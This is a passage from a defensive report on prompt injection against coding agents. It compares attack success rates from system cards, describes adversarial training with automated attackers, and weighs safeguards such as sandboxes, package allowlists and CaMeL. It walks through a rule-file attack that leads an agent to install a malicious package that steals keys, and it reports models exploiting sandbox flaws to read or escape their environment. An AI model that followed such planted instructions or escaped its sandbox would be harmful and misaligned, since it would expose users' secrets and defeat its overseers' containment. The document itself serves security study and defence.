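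Three incidents are also very few. If 40% of attackers used optimised prompts, three incidents picked at random would include none of them 22% of the time, even if investigators always recognised and reported such prompts. Public incidents are not a random sample, either. When thousands of people install a package that contains malware, someone soon notices. But if a rule file makes an agent choose the wrong dependency, the developer may take it for the agent's own mistake and simply correct it.

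An attacker who can get what they want by lying about their job has no reason to run an automated search for a jailbreak prompt. Such searches may also become more worthwhile as models get better at resisting simple deception.

### Prompt injection rates in system cards

Developers usually release a model with a system card, which describes their tests. Recent cards include adaptive tests of prompt injection. A success rate from such a test means little without the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the identity of the attacker.

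Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, breaks the results down by setting and number of attempts, as VentureBeat reported. The attacker was Shade, an adaptive tool from the security firm Gray Swan. The marketing site Digital Applied (2026) quotes a coding result from the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives results from a more general Gray Swan test. The last row below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI reports how often the model resisted, and the table shows how often it did not.

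| Model | Setting | Attacker built by | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | Gray Swan | 1 | Off | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | Gray Swan | 200 | Off | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, extended thinking | Coding | Gray Swan | 200 | On | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | Gray Swan | 200 | Off | 0% |
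| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | Graphical interface | Gray Swan | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | Graphical interface | Gray Swan | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | Not given | 200 per scenario | Not given | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding | Not given | 200 per scenario | Not given | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | Gray Swan | 15 | Not given | 5.5% |
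| Claude Opus 5 | General | Gray Swan | 15 | Not given | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | OpenAI | Average per query | Not given | 0.21% |

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10% of the time with 200, so the single-attempt result understates a persistent attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than 30. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would have been 45%. The lower measured rate means that the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, as in the earlier tests on GPT-5.

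Opus 4.6's zero in the coding test is impressive, but the test was small. The coding rates for Opus 4.5 are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 scenarios. If Anthropic used the same number for Opus 4.6, and 5% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 40 would contain no vulnerable ones about 13% of the time. The rates for the graphical interface, where the agent works from screenshots and clicks, match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. That test was apparently even smaller, but the gap between the coding and graphical-interface results is far too large to be due to chance. The coding result is therefore not a reliable guide for developers whose coding agents also operate a browser or a desktop.

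Fable 5's rate of 0.41% is harder to interpret. It is probably an average over all attempts, because even one scenario out of 40 would be 2.5%. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker could have succeeded once in each of 33 scenarios, or about 33 times in a single scenario. The first possibility would worry developers much more, since a real attacker needs only one working text.

The coding results also don't establish a trend. Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than the earlier Opus 4.6, either because the newer model was easier to hijack or, more likely, because the test had become harder or used a different counting method. Comparisons within one card, such as Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, are more reliable because the developer usually tests both models in the same way.

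OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Astra is the lowest non-zero rate, at 0.21%, down from 3.77%. It covers agents that read many kinds of third-party content, not only coding agents. At 0.21% per attempt, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI built the attacker and used the same approach to train the model, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

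The newest of these cards is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September. Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company goes further, calling the model more resistant than Opus 5. Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

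Resistance to planted text is separate from resistance to a malicious user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and on computer tasks without its production safeguards, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. But Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify, which is the kind of claim the espionage group relied on.

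### Automated attacks as training data

An algorithm that finds working attacks also produces examples of what a model should learn to resist. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red in this way. The company gives only an outline of its method, but a training loop of this kind generally works as follows:

1. The attacker model writes text to plant in a file, web page or tool result, and the current version of the target model attempts an ordinary task that involves reading it.
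2. A grader checks whether the target followed the planted text and whether it finished the user's task.
3. The attacker learns from its successes and failures, as in the reinforcement learning attacks on chat models.
4. Training rewards the target for ignoring the planted text and completing the task.
5. The attacker starts again on the improved target, because its old tricks may no longer work.

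Ideally, the developer would find the model weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\max_{x}\; H(\theta, x) + \lambda\, F(\theta, x)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the planted text, $H$ is 1 if the model obeys it and 0 otherwise, and $F$ is 1 if the model fails at the user's task. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much the developer cares about those failures. If $\lambda$ were zero, a model could get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. A coding agent trained like that would be useless, since it has to follow legitimate instructions in rule files and documentation. OpenAI accordingly describes its aim as strengthening resistance while preserving the model's ability to do legitimate work.

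No one can calculate the maximum over all possible texts, so training uses the best attack the attacker model finds instead. This makes the trained model robust to the kinds of attack that this attacker can find. Adversarial training takes much less compute with attacker models that need only a few dozen queries than with GCG, although these models may miss the strange texts that a gradient search would find.

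A fair test therefore needs attackers that played no part in training. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI had a held-out attacker write half of the prompts in each fixed set. It also used separate attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted all $n$ attempts an attacker was allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on both kinds of test. OpenAI considers this promising evidence that the training generalises, because the multi-turn attackers differed greatly from those used in training.

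The fixed sets exaggerate the improvement, though, because attackers wrote those prompts specifically to jailbreak older GPT models, which were therefore bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that the older models' scores do not represent real traffic. It also ran the jailbreak tests without its production filters, so the results measure the model and not the whole product.

OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses have not returned. It has retired two older prompt injection tests because recent models score too well for the results to distinguish between them. A coding agent that improves attack algorithms, as in *Claudini*, could help developers replace such tests faster. Developers can also run white-box attacks on a model before outsiders have access to it.

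### Limiting the damage when the model obeys

Even a model that resists 99.8% of attacks will sometimes follow a planted instruction. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*, Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI blames set-ups in which a single process, protected only by a classifier, reads untrusted data, runs commands and has access to sensitive systems. Several safeguards separate these abilities, and they work even if the model follows the planted instruction.

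A rule file that swaps a dependency, the attack used in PackHallu, makes a good test case:

1. A developer copies a rule file from a public collection. One passage tells agents to use a package whose name resembles that of a well-known one.
2. The agent framework loads the file, and the developer asks for a program that summarises sales data.
3. The agent writes a program that imports the attacker's package, then installs the package from the public index.
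4. The agent runs the program to test it. Hidden code in the package reads the access keys on the machine and sends them to the attacker.
5. The developer commits the program, which carries the package to colleagues and customers.

The theft needs several things to go right for the attacker, so its probability is a product:

$$p(\text{theft}) = p(\text{import}) \times p(\text{install} \mid \text{import}) \times p(\text{keys readable} \mid \text{install}) \times p(\text{keys leave} \mid \text{readable})$$

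If the agent writes the import half the time and nothing else prevents the theft, it succeeds 50% of the time. If other controls reduce the remaining factors to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the success rate falls to 0.3%, even though the model is just as easy to fool. This benefit disappears if one mistake removes all the controls at once, such as when a developer runs the agent outside its usual environment to save time.

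Many products also have an approval step before a command runs, and with Opus 5.5, Anthropic added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Approval steps have had flaws, mainly because text that misleads an agent can also mislead the person or system approving its actions.

#### Reviewing rule files

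A team can treat a rule file as code and require a second person to read each change before it takes effect. The framework can store a fingerprint of the approved file and refuse to load any version that doesn't match. This check doesn't depend on judging whether the text is hostile.

Review stops the attack at the outset if the reader notices the unfamiliar package name. It fails if the name looks plausible, so attackers choose plausible names. A reader may also skim a file of several hundred lines or miss characters that the editor doesn't display. Automatic detectors can reduce what people have to read, but the ones tested on rule files missed many attacks or raised too many false alarms.

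Reviewing rule files takes a few minutes for each new or changed file. This is little work for a team with one rule file but a lot for someone who tries a new collection every week. Reviewing them also does nothing about the same passage in a README or a tool result.

#### Approved package lists

The safeguard that fits this attack most closely is for a company to run its own package index, containing only approved packages, and block access to the public one. In the example, the agent still writes the import, but the installation fails. The agent may then go back to the genuine package, as Claude Code often did in the PackHallu tests.

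The block has to operate outside the agent's control. If the agent can edit the setting that names the index, an attacker can use the rule file to instruct it to do so. The agent might also follow an instruction to copy the attacker's code directly into the project, without installing anything.

A list of permitted package names would not have stopped the Nx attack, since Nx was a genuine package that many companies would have approved. A lock file protects better against this kind of attack. It records the exact version of each dependency and a fingerprint of its contents, so a malicious new release isn't installed until someone updates the file. Some teams also wait a few days before accepting any new release, to give others time to discover malware.

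These controls slow developers down. Someone has to examine each requested package, and an agent working overnight may stop at the first one that isn't on the list. A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes exceptions for them.

#### Sandboxes

A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit what a process can reach. A coding agent in a sandbox might be able to read and change files in the project folder but not see the rest of the disk. Programs that the agent starts have the same limits, so the hidden code in the attacker's package couldn't read access keys in the developer's home folder, alter other projects or install itself permanently on the machine.

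A sandbox protects the developer's machine during the session, but a malicious package inside it can still read everything in the project folder, which often includes configuration files with passwords. More importantly, the sandbox doesn't keep the package out of the product. The program that the agent wrote leaves the sandbox when the developer commits it, and the hidden code then runs on colleagues' machines, on the build server, and perhaps on customers' systems.

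Sandboxes can have flaws too. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files outside its environment, and Anthropic rated the incident as low-severity. OpenAI's models escaped from their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw. Ordinary malware in a package is unlikely to carry such an exploit, but a capable agent that has accepted a hostile instruction might look for one. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox, which outside security teams can inspect for flaws.

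Developers have to add an exception to a sandbox for each outside resource their tests need, such as a database, a phone connected by cable or another project on the same disk. Those who tire of this may turn the sandbox off.

#### Network limits and narrow credentials

The keys are useless to the attacker until they leave the machine. A network limit allows connections only to listed addresses, such as the model provider, the company's package index and its code host. The attacker's own server won't be on the list, so the hidden code can read the keys but not send them there.

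Attackers can get round network limits by using an address that the company has to allow. The Nx malware uploaded stolen data to GitHub, which many development teams could not block without stopping their own work. A stricter limit could allow only the company's own repositories, but a filter that checks only the site's name can't distinguish between repositories. Network limits also prevent the agent from reading most documentation on the web. Some teams may accept that for routine work and lift the limits for research, when the agent has no access to secrets.

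Narrow credentials limit what an attacker can do after stealing them. The agent gets a token that expires after an hour and works for only one repository, with no access to the company's cloud account, instead of the developer's own keys. If the attacker's package steals the token, the attacker can use it only briefly and on few systems. In the Amazon Q incident, a broad token let the attacker into the repository.

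A token must still permit whatever the task requires. An agent that is supposed to commit its work needs permission to write to the repository, and that permission is enough for an attacker to get the bad dependency into the product. Narrow credentials mainly create more administrative work for the developer, because each project needs its own tokens and jobs may fail when one expires.

#### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

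CaMeL goes further than these controls by changing how the agent chooses its actions. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and an ordinary program:

- A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted text. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls in order.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts information from it, such as a date or an address. It can't call any tools.
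- An interpreter runs the planning model's program. It records where each piece of data came from, and before each tool call it checks whether the rules permit that data to be used in that way.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. A passage hidden in the notes can't add a step that deletes files, because the plan was complete before any model read the notes. The passage could still supply a false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from the notes, so a rule can require the user to confirm before the agent sends the report to anyone outside the company.

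Whether CaMeL protects against the attacker's passage in the rule file depends on whether the system trusts the file. If the planning model reads the file as part of its instructions, the passage goes straight into the plan and CaMeL offers no protection. If the system treats the file as untrusted, the passage can't add an installation step, but a legitimate rule about which test command to run can't change the plan either, even though developers write rule files to give such instructions.

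One compromise is to let the quarantined model extract specific values from the file, such as a package name, and have the interpreter accept only names on an approved list. The developer then gets some benefit from the rule file, although most of the protection comes from the list. A model that has read untrusted files may also include the attacker's import in code it writes. CaMeL can record that this code came from an untrusted source and stop the agent from running it, but almost all the code in a repository has the same status, so a strict rule would prevent the agent from testing its own work.

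CaMeL completed 77% of the office tasks in AgentDojo with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The drop in completed tasks would probably be greater for debugging, which is hard to plan in advance. Developers also have to write the rules that the interpreter enforces, and frequent requests for confirmation might lead users to approve everything.

Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information to block indirect prompt injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. "Deterministically" means that a fixed rule decides the outcome. An attacker therefore gains nothing by optimising the planted text to be more persuasive or by repeating the attempt, unless the rule has a gap or the text reaches the model through a source that the system trusts.
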